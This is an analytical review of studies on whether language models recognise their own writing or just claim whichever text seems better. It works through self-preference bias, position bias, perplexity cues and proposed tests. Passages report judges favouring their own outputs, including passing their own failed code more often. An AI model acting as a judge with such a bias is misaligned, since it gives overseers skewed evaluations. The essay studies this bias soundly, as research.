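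Real models do have cutoffs this extreme. In Barkhordar and Thapa's single-text test, GPT-5 claimed none of the 1,668 pieces of code it saw and declined to answer on 5% to 10% of them, typically because it couldn't know. Claude Haiku claimed at most 6% on any of the three problem sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast claimed between 58% and 97%. No model's balanced accuracy exceeded 58% on any set.

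The compression also makes it harder to tell how closely authorship and quality judgments are related. St. Amand and colleagues asked models whether a single response met their own standards, and R² between those answers and the authorship answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. A low R² is weak evidence that the two judgments are independent. When nearly all scores on both questions are close to 0.5, random error accounts for more of the variation in scores, which lowers the correlation even if the same preferences influence both answers.

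(An evaluator with two texts also has more to go on. It sees about twice as much writing and can compare the texts directly, which would help a model that really was looking for its own style. So not all of the drop in the strong models' scores has to come from the quality heuristic.)

### One text and ten possible authors

An October 2025 study by Bai and colleagues used only single texts and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and several Chinese models. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy. Each then judged all the texts without seeing the prompts.

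In the first task, models had to say whether they had written a given text. Their accuracy averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". Most models answered "no" most of the time. The lowest score, 11.4% on the long texts, is what a model would get by answering "yes" almost every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that mostly answered "yes" on those texts.

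Bai and colleagues treat a score below 90% as a failure, which is too strict. A model that accepts half of its own texts and only a tenth of everyone else's clearly has some ability, with a balanced accuracy of 0.70, but it would fail because its plain accuracy would be 86%. The study's F1 scores are better evidence. F1 combines the share of a model's own texts that it claims with the share of its claims that are right. The model in this example would have an F1 of 42%, and one that always said "yes" would have 18%. None of the ten models tested reached 30%.

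In the second task, the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten names. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time on both sets of texts, and random guessing would have given 10%. But on the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT model or Claude, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. On the short texts, 94.0% of the answers named one of them.

Scores near 10% are almost guaranteed when verdicts cluster like this. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so an evaluator that always gives the same name is right exactly 10% of the time. GPT-4.1, for example, named itself as the author of every text in both sets. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves on the long texts, and five on the short ones.

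### Good writing goes to the famous names

Four of the models, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM-4.5, gave reasons that the researchers could read. In these, the models often ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini at the top and linked good writing to them. Claude suggested that Chinese models might have slightly different patterns. Gemini's "flash" label came up as a sign of speed over depth. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed the name "gpt-5" as fake because it had no information that such a model had been released.

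If this reasoning drove the verdicts, quality still matters when there is no second text to compare. In a pair, a model claims the text it judges to be good, but with a list of names it attributes such a text to GPT or Claude, which for most models means naming a different model. The habit that makes strong models look self-aware in pairs would then make nearly all models look unaware when they choose from a list.

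When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in five of ten tries, while the other nine models always gave the right family. In the yes/no task, it claimed to have written nearly half of all the texts. Bai and colleagues suggest that it claimed the good texts because it associated good writing with Claude and identified itself as Claude.

The explanation is plausible, but it relies on the reasons the models gave for their choices, which may not be the actual causes. Nobody checked whether the models were more likely to attribute better texts to GPT or Claude. Since 97.7% of the verdicts named one of these two families, the quality of a particular text can hardly have made much difference. The models may have considered all the texts good enough for a famous author, or they may have guessed the names they had seen most often in training, and either would produce the same totals.

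Some of the reasoning did refer to style. GPT-5 once noted that Claude often uses phrases of the form "not merely X but Y" and took this as a clue that Claude had written a text that was actually by Gemini. When the researchers counted how often each model wrote "not merely" in the long texts, Gemini used it most and Claude rarely did.

Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text changed little. Their accuracy stayed around 10%, and they kept attributing the text to GPT and Claude.

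### Models from late 2026

By late 2026 the best models had become much better at this sort of question. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five recent models one text at a time and asked which AI model had written it, without giving them a list to choose from. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

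The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right company.

| Model asked | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts by the other eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 |

The quality heuristic can't produce the top three scores in the first column. All three companies make highly regarded models, so a rule that attributes good writing to a famous name wouldn't tell them apart. The models must have learned how each company's models write. Their explanations support this, mentioning, for example, that Claude puts spaces around its dashes and that Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

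*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) had reported earlier signs of this. Models could identify the family of the model they were interacting with, most reliably when that family was their own.

The old habit has not gone away, however. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, much as the 2025 models had. Even the three stronger models fell back on the famous companies when they didn't know the author. For most of the texts by open models that they credited to Claude, they cited few of the traits they otherwise associated with it. (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions. Their texts do share some of Claude's habits, and Anthropic has accused both developers of training on Claude's output.)

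Desai and colleagues asked models who wrote the text, and a model could answer that well without being able to recognize its own writing. A model can also recognize which company's model wrote a text without recognizing the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and tended to name an older model from the same company. A Claude model that says "Claude" when it sees its own story is right about the family, but it would probably say the same about a story by another Claude model.

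It isn't clear how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from the models, because the studies also used different methods. Bai and colleagues limited each reply to 50 tokens, a few dozen words at most, and counted only the exact model as correct. Desai and colleagues had the models list their observations and weigh them before answering, and the best scores are for naming the company. When Bai and colleagues scored by model family in a small preliminary experiment, accuracy didn't improve, so the looser scoring probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

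### Why the earlier studies disagreed

St. Amand and colleagues argue that some studies found self-recognition and others didn't because the studies were largely measuring different things. For example, they differed in whose text a model had to tell apart from its own. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests by Laine and colleagues, models had to distinguish their own text from human text, and they did better than chance. A model can do this just by knowing what AI writing looks like.

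When the rivals are other models, their strength matters most. Panickssery and colleagues' best result on pairs was 73.5%, for GPT-4, the strongest of the three models they tested. By the slopes above, a strong evaluator with weaker rivals should do well whether or not it recognizes its own text. Davidson and colleagues' panel also included weak evaluators, whose low scores pulled the average down to near chance. Both studies could have been measuring mostly the models' preference for better text.

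Judging one text at a time moves all models' scores closer to chance. In Panickssery and colleagues' single-text tests, every model except GPT-4 scored near chance before being trained on the task. Bai and colleagues used only single texts, and their list of names let the models credit good writing to someone else. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against self-recognition than they seem. High scores are also weaker evidence for self-recognition when a model's text is compared with text from weaker models.

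Both of the newer studies tested GPT-4.1. St. Amand and colleagues showed it the original request with each single text and told it that half the texts were its own, and it did well on all four kinds of task. Bai and colleagues gave it neither piece of information. It usually answered no when they asked whether it had written a text, but always named itself when they asked which of the ten models had written it.

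## Why would a model take the best answer for its own?

Weak models' choices are harder to explain than those of strong models, which are usually right when they claim the better of two texts. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, scored well below chance in the 2024 experiment, so it could tell the texts apart but usually claimed the wrong one.

A model's training may have led it to treat good text as its own. Or it may have no usable way to tell who wrote a text, and judge which text is better instead. It may also predict that its answers are better than most, so choosing the better one is a sensible guess. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

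### Training toward a reward

Davidson and colleagues looked for the cause in how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by experts. The model learns to treat such answers as likely, but when it writes on its own, each word it picks becomes part of the context for the next, and small departures from what an expert would write add up. It may therefore assign a high probability to an expert's answer and still be unable to write one like it. The next stage is preference tuning, in which raters compare several answers to the same question and developers adjust the model toward the ones the raters like, using a score called the reward to stand in for the raters' approval.

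This tuning trains a model to produce high-reward text. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model might therefore regard any high-reward text as its own, even text it would almost never have produced. They expect this "self is best" effect to be strongest in weaker models, whose own writing falls furthest short of that goal. That fits the scores, since it was generally the weaker models that claimed other models' answers.

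The conjecture doesn't explain why models from different companies agree on which answers are best, so the group added another. If each company collects ratings from a large enough pool of people, the pools will probably have similar tastes, and the companies' models will be trained toward nearly the same reward. This is plausible, but the agreement could also come from the large overlap in the models' training data, or from some answers really being better than others. Agreement about quality also doesn't particularly support "self is best", because it fits any explanation in which models claim the better text as their own.

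The explanation is weak where it moves from "text that earns a reward" to "text I wrote", because the training described above never requires the model to identify who wrote an answer. A student who spends years imitating great essays doesn't come to believe they wrote the originals, although the student, unlike the model, can remember their own writing.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It measures entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident about the next word. OLMo-3 32B is useful here because copies exist from several stages of its training. The raw model was no more confident when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. After the imitation stage, it was more confident on its own text, but only if the text appeared as the assistant's reply. After preference tuning, it was more confident on its own text in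 every format, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the difference.

Training an assistant does seem to create some response to "self", specifically to text the model wrote. If preference tuning had simply taught OLMo that good text is its own, the gap between its own text and other models' text might have shrunk at that stage, at least where the other models wrote better. The result is weak evidence against the conjecture, because G. and Lindsey measured confidence without asking OLMo who wrote the texts, and they didn't sort the other models' texts by quality.

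### Answering an easier question

The second possibility is that the model can't tell which text it wrote, so it answers the question of which is better instead. Psychologists call this attribute substitution when people do it. This explanation doesn't require a special link between "self" and "best".

Substitution explains why models give such similar answers to the recognition prompt and the preference prompt. It is also consistent with results drifting toward chance when Davidson and colleagues paired answers to unrelated questions. It suggests that models should behave differently when they can decline to claim authorship, which a pairwise test doesn't allow. In one piece of reasoning that Bai and colleagues published, GPT-5 was judging a single text and leaned toward "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea".

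Substitution doesn't explain why the model doesn't use a better cue, even though the texts contain one. St. Amand and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, models generally got better at identifying their own text, even in formats they hadn't been trained on. Before fine-tuning, the models had apparently not learned to connect the cue with the question. Bai and colleagues suggest that companies may deliberately train their models not to recognize their own writing, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness, but they had no way to check this.

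### Guessing from one's own rank

A model could also reach the better text by a reasonable inference. Suppose it can tell which of two texts is better but has no other clue about authorship, and suppose its own text is the better one in a share p of comparisons. Then

accuracy from claiming the better text = p, and
accuracy from claiming the worse text = 1 − p.

A model that expects its text to be better than a random rival's 70% of the time should claim the better text as its own. If that expectation is correct, the model will be right 70% of the time. Claiming the better text is then the best guess available, even though the model isn't recognizing its own writing.

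By the same reasoning, a weak model should claim the worse text as its own. If its text wins only 20% of comparisons, it scores 20% by claiming the better text and would score 80% by claiming the worse one. The two scores always add up to 100%, so the better strategy never scores below chance. A score reliably below chance therefore shows that the model lacks information about its own rank or doesn't use it. GPT-3.5-turbo would have scored 69% by reversing all its verdicts, which is higher than any of the ten models actually scored on pairs with no length limit.

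Poor judgment of quality doesn't rescue the weak model. Let q be how often it correctly identifies the better text, whoever wrote it. Claiming the text it judges to be better then gives

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, this comes to 32%, while claiming the other text would give 68%. Poorer judgment moves both figures toward 50%, but claiming the text that seems worse remains the better policy as long as q is above 0.5.

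A model that knew how good its answers usually are could do even better by claiming the answer whose quality is closest to its own average. Suppose the quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the rival's average is 2 points higher or lower than the evaluator's. If the evaluator judges quality perfectly, its accuracy is as follows.

| Rule | Stronger rival | Weaker rival |
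|---|---|---|
| Claim the better text | 8% | 92% |
| Claim the worse text | 92% | 8% |
| Claim the text closest to one's usual standard | 86% | 86% |

Under the last rule, accuracy would be high against both rivals. But in St. Amand and colleagues' tests, accuracy was higher against weaker rivals, as in the first row.

The rank explanation could still hold if weak models are wrong about themselves, and there is some evidence that they would be. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate one another and asked each for its chance of winning before it saw the other side's arguments. The average was 72.9%, though only one side can win a debate, and even the least confident model averaged 65.4%. Overconfidence did not correlate with benchmark performance. If weak models also expect their own text to be the better one in an authorship test,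 they will claim the better text and be wrong most of the time.

These numbers may not reflect a stable belief, though. When models debated copies of themselves, they put their chances of winning at 64.1% on average, but this fell to 50.0% when the prompt said that their chance was exactly 50%. Weak models' verdicts also contradict any expectation of winning most comparisons. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) compared how often each model picked its own answer as better with how often it really was better. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, when it was better 66% of the time. Weaker models picked their own answers too rarely, often preferring another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

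*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) offers less direct evidence. Players in Kim's game guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so lower guesses do better against opponents who reason well. Of 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Those 21 guessed even lower, by 1.15 points on average, when the prompt described the opponents as AI models "like you". Kim concludes that they rank themselves above other AI models. But a model might also guess lower because it expects similar opponents to follow the same reasoning. For most of the 21, adding "like you" also didn't change the typical guess.

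The rank explanation also fits poorly with Bai and colleagues' results, in which models chose from a list of ten names and most credited GPT or Claude. A model confident of its own superiority should have named itself.

### Cues that real recognition could use

One cue that does depend on authorship is familiarity. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it can measure how predictable it finds any text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N words,

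perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)).

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) A model's own text should have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing words to which it gave high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that each of the six judges whose probabilities they could obtain had lower perplexity, on average, on its own answers than on other models'.

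Familiarity is an imperfect cue, since a cliché or a famous quotation is predictable whoever repeats it. Familiarity can also affect judgments of quality. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of their judges favored low-perplexity answers, meaning those more predictable to the judge, and that for most judges it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all self-preference, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the texts most predictable to each judge and still found some self-preference. On a scale where 1 means none, it was 1.48 for coding problems but only 1.03 for health questions.

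Familiarity can't easily explain the weak models' mistakes. A model that picked the more familiar text would usually pick its own and score above chance, even if it wrote poorly.

Larger models, at least, respond to the cue. G. and Lindsey had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was most confident when reading its own. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But a model may detect that a text is familiar and still not use this when asked who wrote it. As G. and Lindsey point out, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* found that perplexity was a poor predictor of which texts the model claimed as its own.

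Another cue is what the model was about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply didn't have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against an earlier internal state that represented what it was going to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such introspective abilities are unreliable.

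G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had supplied the opening. The model usually detected that someone had, but it stopped doing so when they replaced its stored processing of the request with that of a request to describe haggis. This check didn't use the internal measure of surprise that affects the model's confidence. One system can therefore respond to familiar text while a separate one produces the model's answer about where the text came from.

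Both experiments concern text in the same conversation. In an ordinary self-recognition test, the internal state that led to the saved answer is gone. The assistant-tag format comes closest to restoring it, because the model rereads the original request before it reaches the answer. It could in principle form a new plan and compare the text with it. But the models St. Amand and colleagues tested typically did worse in that format, so they don't seem to have gained much from any such comparison.

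### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The rank explanation looks easiest to test. Researchers could tell a model that its answers lose 80% of comparisons with the rival's, then ask which text it wrote. A model that infers authorship from rank should switch to the worse text, while one that is answering the easier question of which text is better would probably still choose the better one. Prasad and Nguyen's debates suggest that models adjust their stated chances when given such a figure, so a failure to switch would be evidence against the rank explanation.

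Testing "self is best" requires changing the training. Researchers could train copies of the same base model, rewarding one for brief answers and another for thorough ones. The conjecture predicts that each copy will claim as its own the kind of text its reward favored, even when another model wrote it. Substitution predicts the same, because the reward also shapes what the model considers good. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers could tell the copy trained on thorough answers that brevity is now the standard of quality. If it started claiming brief texts, it would be following its current judgment of quality. If it kept claiming thorough ones, the link between "self" and reward would look more like something it had learned in training.

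The same design could test the conjecture about raters, by training copies of a model on ratings from groups with opposite tastes and checking whether the copies still claim the same answers. No study found so far has varied the training this way. St. Amand and colleagues did train models to claim particular texts, but they taught the answer to the authorship question directly and did not change the original reward.

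## How can results show whether a model recognised its text or only preferred it?

Researchers can sometimes tell recognition from preference without new texts. Two calculations need only published scores, and a more direct test adds one question about the same pairs.

### Adding up two models' scores

When two models share one taste and always claim the text they judge better, their accuracies against each other add up to 1, as in the invented panel earlier. When they sometimes disagree, the relation is

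accuracy of A + accuracy of B = 1 + (share of pairs where both claim their own text) − (share where both claim the other's).

In the 2024 security-question experiment, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.88 against GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 0.30 against Opus. These scores add up to 1.18, so both models must have picked their own text on at least 18% of the pairs. Sampling error in the total is at most about 0.04, so it is unlikely to explain the excess over 1.

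Panickssery and colleagues used the same reasoning for preference. The self-preference scores for each pair of models added up to more than 1, so they concluded that both models must prefer their own text on part of the data. That doesn't quite follow, because they averaged the models' confidence instead of counting how often each model chose its own text. If one model prefers its own text with confidence 0.9 and the other with confidence 0.3, the scores add up to 1.2 even though both models favor the first model's text.

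Vote counts can also mislead when one model is less reliable than the other. Suppose Opus and GPT-3.5-turbo both prefer Opus's text in the same 88% of pairs. A perfectly reliable GPT-3.5-turbo would then score 0.12. If it chose purely by position on 47% of the pairs, it would score 0.5 on those and 0.30 overall. Added to Opus's 0.88, that again gives 1.18, even though neither model favors its own text.

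A figure of 47% is realistic, since GPT-3.5 changed its preference between summaries 58% of the time when their order was swapped. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%, across 27 sets of choices by models released in 2024 or earlier.

When the stronger model is the unreliable one, the total falls below 1 instead. Llama 3 8B strongly prefers the first answer. It outscored Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo, but its totals with them are only 0.92 and 0.95.

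Unreliability moves a score toward 0.5 but never past it, so the safest sign of a pull toward one's own text is a pair of models that both score above 0.5 against each other. Only two of the 15 pairs among the six models in the earlier table meet this condition. In one, Opus and Llama 3 70B both scored 0.52. In the other, Opus scored 0.59 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.52. The scores of 0.52 are too close to chance to be strong evidence.

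The total of 1.18 is also the highest among those 15 pairs, tied with the pair of Opus and Gemini. The average for the 15 pairs is 1.06, and the average for all ten models in the experiment is 1.04.

### Separating quality from a bonus for one's own text

The total doesn't reveal how far apart two models are in quality. Davidson and colleagues had a scoring model that could help, but in its original form it gives all rival answers the same average score. An evaluator's advantage therefore mixes how good its text is with how much it favors that text for being its own. Adding a term for quality separates the two:

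P(i picks its own text over j's) = Φ((q_i − q_j + r_i)/√2).

Here q_i is the average quality of model i's texts, on a scale shared by all evaluators, and r_i is a bonus that only model i gives to its own texts. The quality term is an addition to the published model, and Davidson and colleagues did none of the calculations below that depend on it.

For Opus and GPT-3.5-turbo, working backward from the two accuracies gives

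q_Opus − q_GPT + r_Opus = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.88) = 1.66, and
q_GPT − q_Opus + r_GPT = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.30) = −0.74,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score. Adding the two lines cancels the quality terms and leaves r_Opus + r_GPT = 0.92. If the bonuses are equal, each is 0.46 and the quality gap is 1.20. Given a rival text of equal quality, either model would then pick its own with probability Φ(0.46/√2), or about 0.63.

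Splitting the bonus equally between the two models is an assumption, because two equations can't determine three unknowns. If Opus had the whole bonus, its accuracy on texts of equal quality would be 0.74 and GPT-3.5-turbo's would be 0.50. Swapping these two accuracies would fit the two scores just as well.

With results from more models, we don't need to assume anything about the split. Three models give six accuracies and only five unknowns (three bonuses and two quality gaps). Six models give 30 accuracies and 11 unknowns. The table shows the results of a least-squares fit to the six models' scores. Sampling error could move each equal-quality figure by about 0.02.

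| Evaluator | Average accuracy against the other five | Estimated equal-quality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Of the two strongest models, only Opus keeps a clear bonus. Llama 3 70B's high accuracy seems to come entirely from the other models liking its text too. GPT-3.5-turbo has the lowest accuracy but the second-largest bonus, because it usually claimed the other model's text, but less often than expected from how the rest of the panel judged its writing.

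(In this fit, "quality" means whatever the six models jointly favor. St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy at equal quality from human votes instead.)

Position bias can distort these estimates badly. Suppose neither model gives its own text a bonus, the quality gap is 1.66, and only GPT-3.5-turbo has a position bias, which adds 2 to the score of whichever text is in its favored position. It would pick its own text 59% of the time in that position and less than 1% of the time in the other. The average is 30%, so this explanation fits the observed scores exactly as well as two bonuses of 0.46 do. If both models had the same position bias, it couldn't create a false bonus, but it would make a real one look smaller.

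The remedy is to keep the two orders separate in the analysis. For Llama 3 8B, with its accuracies of 96% in one order and 16% in the other, the average advantage is

d = (Φ⁻¹(0.96) + Φ⁻¹(0.16))/√2 = 0.53.

Without position bias, Llama 3 8B would have picked its own text about 65% of the time instead of 56%. This estimate is rough because it lumps nine rivals together, but it suggests that the table's 0.45 for the model is too low.

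### Private taste and recognition

Even a perfectly measured bonus could come from private taste instead of recognition. Private taste means a preference that other models don't share and that the model's own writing satisfies. For example, a model might like dry jokes more than other models do and put them in its answers for that reason. It would then rate its own answers higher than the rest of the panel does. If it also claimed whichever answer it liked best, it would get a bonus on the authorship question without recognising its own writing.

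The extra confidence that G. and Lindsey measured in models reading their own text is just as ambiguous. It could help a model recognize its writing, but it could equally make the writing seem better to the model.

It isn't clear that private taste is usually strong. Żatuchin reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin could separate each writer's general appeal and each judge's general liking for AI text from any extra preference a judge had for its own text. That extra preference was 1.9 percentage points. Of the 120 possible ways to match judges to writers, 17 gave a figure at least that large, so the result could easily be chance.

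The shared taste was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The design would very probably have detected a leftover of five points, but not one below about three. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The underlying counts are public.)

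Position bias could have distorted this analysis too. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the items when one description was its own, compared with 26% otherwise. This made it appear to disfavor its own text by almost 20 points. When Żatuchin kept only the items on which the model made the same choice in both orders, it favored its own text by about 2 points.

Żatuchin found a much larger leftover, 14.8 points, in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using two passages, one written by a model. A passage that a model writes to answer a question will contain what the model already believes, so it may favor its own passage just because it agrees with it. The product descriptions all used the same facts, so models had much less to agree or disagree with.

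A model can also correctly claim an answer as its own because it agrees with it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the judges to become worse at picking out their own answers, but the judges became better. Mahbub and Feng concluded that, once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

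When a model claims an answer it agrees with, whether this counts as recognition depends on how it uses the agreement. It might infer that it wrote the answer that says B because it would have said B itself, which is a sensible use of self-knowledge. It might instead reach the same verdict because B seems correct, which is the quality heuristic again.

It would help a little to fit the scoring model separately to answers about which text the model wrote and answers about which it prefers. If the model claims authorship based only on preference, the bonus for its own text should be the same size in both fits. A larger bonus on the authorship question would suggest that the model is using some further information. Equal bonuses would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognises its text may also prefer it for that reason.

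### When a model claims the text it likes less

A more direct test is to ask a model which text in each pair it wrote and which it prefers, then look only at the pairs where it prefers the rival's text. In those pairs, a model that uses the quality heuristic should claim the rival's text, while one that recognises its own writing should at least sometimes claim its own.

Here is an invented example with 200 pairs.

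| | Claims its own text | Claims the rival's text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers its own text | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Prefers the rival's text | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The model correctly identifies its own text in 132 of 200 pairs, or 66%, but that total alone doesn't show whether it recognised the text or only preferred it. The 24 pairs where it identifies its own text despite preferring the other one are more informative. If the model simply claimed the text it said it preferred, with a 10% error rate, it would claim its own text in 108 of the 120 pairs where it prefers that text, as it does here, but in only 8 of the other 80.

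Researchers can't just assume the 10%, because the stated preferences are noisy too. Some of the 80 pairs will be close calls in which the model would prefer its own text if asked again. When researchers ask the same question twice, changes from "own" to "rival" should be about as common as changes from "rival" to "own", because the order of the two askings makes no difference. If 12 of the 120 change, about 12 of the 80 should change too, rather than the 8 that a 10% rate would give.

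This weakens the evidence considerably. A count of 24 would be almost impossible by chance if the expected count were 8, but if each of the 36 mismatches in the table were equally likely to go either way, at least 24 would go in this direction about one time in thirty.

So researchers need to repeat the preference question and count how many of the 80 verdicts change. The 24 claims are strong evidence that the model is using something other than its preference if 8 verdicts change, but hardly any evidence if 22 do. The repeat should be in a fresh conversation and use slightly different wording, because some studies set their models to give nearly the same reply every time. An exact repeat would then change almost no verdicts, even if a small change in wording would alter many of them.

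The main advantage of this test is that it controls for the model's own taste as well as for quality that judges agree on. The model has just indicated which text it prefers, so its taste, such as a liking for dry jokes, can't explain why it claims to have written the other one.

A model that claims the answer it likes less may still be relying on a cue other than authorship. For example, it might prefer the clearer answer but claim the longer one, and its own might happen to be longer. Researchers could check for this by replacing the model's answer with a similar one from a third model, then asking the model again which answer it prefers and which it wrote. If it still claims the answer it likes less just as often, authorship isn't the reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a similar control for self-preference and finds that a judge's uncertainty alone can produce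 what looks like a bias toward its own answers.

A negative result would prove less than a positive one. If recognising its own text makes a model like it more, the texts it recognises will mostly be among the 120 pairs where it prefers its own. The remaining 80 will largely be pairs where it failed to recognise its text, so the test will find no sign of recognition. Very strong models are also hard to test this way because they seldom prefer a weak model's text.

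### Has anyone run this test?

No published study seems to have run exactly this test, but several have run similar ones. Mahbub and Feng asked judges both questions about 6,669 pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. The two verdicts correlated at 0.63, so judges were more likely to claim the wrong answer as their own when they also preferred it.

A correlation can't replace the test. The invented table above has a correlation of 0.62. If the four counts were 102, 18, 18 and 62 instead, the correlation would be almost the same, but the mismatches would be evenly split, as expected from a model that only copies its preferences. Mahbub and Feng's correlation is consistent with either pattern.

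Panickssery and colleagues also compared the two answers pair by pair. Before any extra training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary was moderately correlated with its confidence that the summary was better (0.41 on one set of news articles and 0.37 on the other, where 1 means identical rankings). With correlations this size, the two judgments could often differ, but much of the difference could be noise because GPT-3.5 is so sensitive to order.

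*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* splits the data by whether the judge recognized its own output, then measures bias in each group. On coding problems, judges that recognized their own failed code were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass it as they were to pass failed code from unrelated models. The ratio was 0.72 when they didn't recognize it. Judges were therefore more likely to favor code they claimed, but the quality heuristic, which is to claim whichever answer seems best, also predicts this. A judge that mistakenly thinks its code works may claim it for that reason.

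The quickest way to run the test is probably to use the results that St. Amand and colleagues released. They compared the two questions only through averages, but their results may be enough to count how often a model chose one text as its own but preferred the other. Someone would still have to repeat the preference question to find out how many such cases to expect from noise.

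## What remains when the rival answers are equally good?

Researchers can also test for recognition by showing each evaluator a rival answer that is as good as its own. A model that merely picks the better answer as its own should then score 0.5, so a higher score needs another explanation. Researchers can define "as good" in several ways, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

| What they match | How | What can still differ |
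|---|---|---|
| Arena scores | Use only rivals with similar scores | Quality on this task or in this answer |
| Arena scores | Use all rivals, fit a line and read it where the scores are equal | The same, and the line may have the wrong shape |
| Correctness | Pair right answers with right ones and wrong with wrong | Clarity, length and style |
| Length | Trim every answer to the same size | What the answers say |
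| Outside ratings | Pair answers that other judges rated alike | Whatever only the evaluator likes |
| The evaluator's own ratings | Pair answers that it likes equally | Cues that have nothing to do with liking |

### Accuracy at equal Arena scores

The lines that St. Amand and colleagues fitted to their results give an estimate for every evaluator. It is the evaluator's average accuracy, minus the part that the line puts down to stronger or weaker rivals:

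equal-quality accuracy = average accuracy − β × (average score distance).

With two texts in the user-tag format, 21 of the 23 evaluators with an Arena score were above 0.5. For 17 of them, the whole 95% interval was above 0.5. The mean was 0.599. With one text at a time, 19 of the 23 were above 0.5, and the mean was 0.540.

| Evaluator | Arena score | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 1402 | 0.784 | 0.514 |
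| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1448 | 0.750 | 0.514 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1447 | 0.722 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1211 | 0.643 | 0.554 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1413 | 0.530 | 0.601 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1360 | 0.440 | 0.459 |

Llama 3.1 8B's result is surprising, since the model scored well below chance on several kinds of task. Its estimate is also the least reliable, because it had no rivals near its own level. The next-lowest Arena score in the panel is 1293, and its rivals were about 170 points stronger on average. To adjust for that gap, the line adds about 0.26 to the model's actual average of just under 0.4. This adjustment assumes that score distance matters equally for every evaluator. If it mattered only 40% as much for Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate would fall to about 0.5.

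Qwen 3.0 80B's estimate hardly depends on the line. Its rivals were only about 30 points weaker on average, so the correction is less than 0.05.

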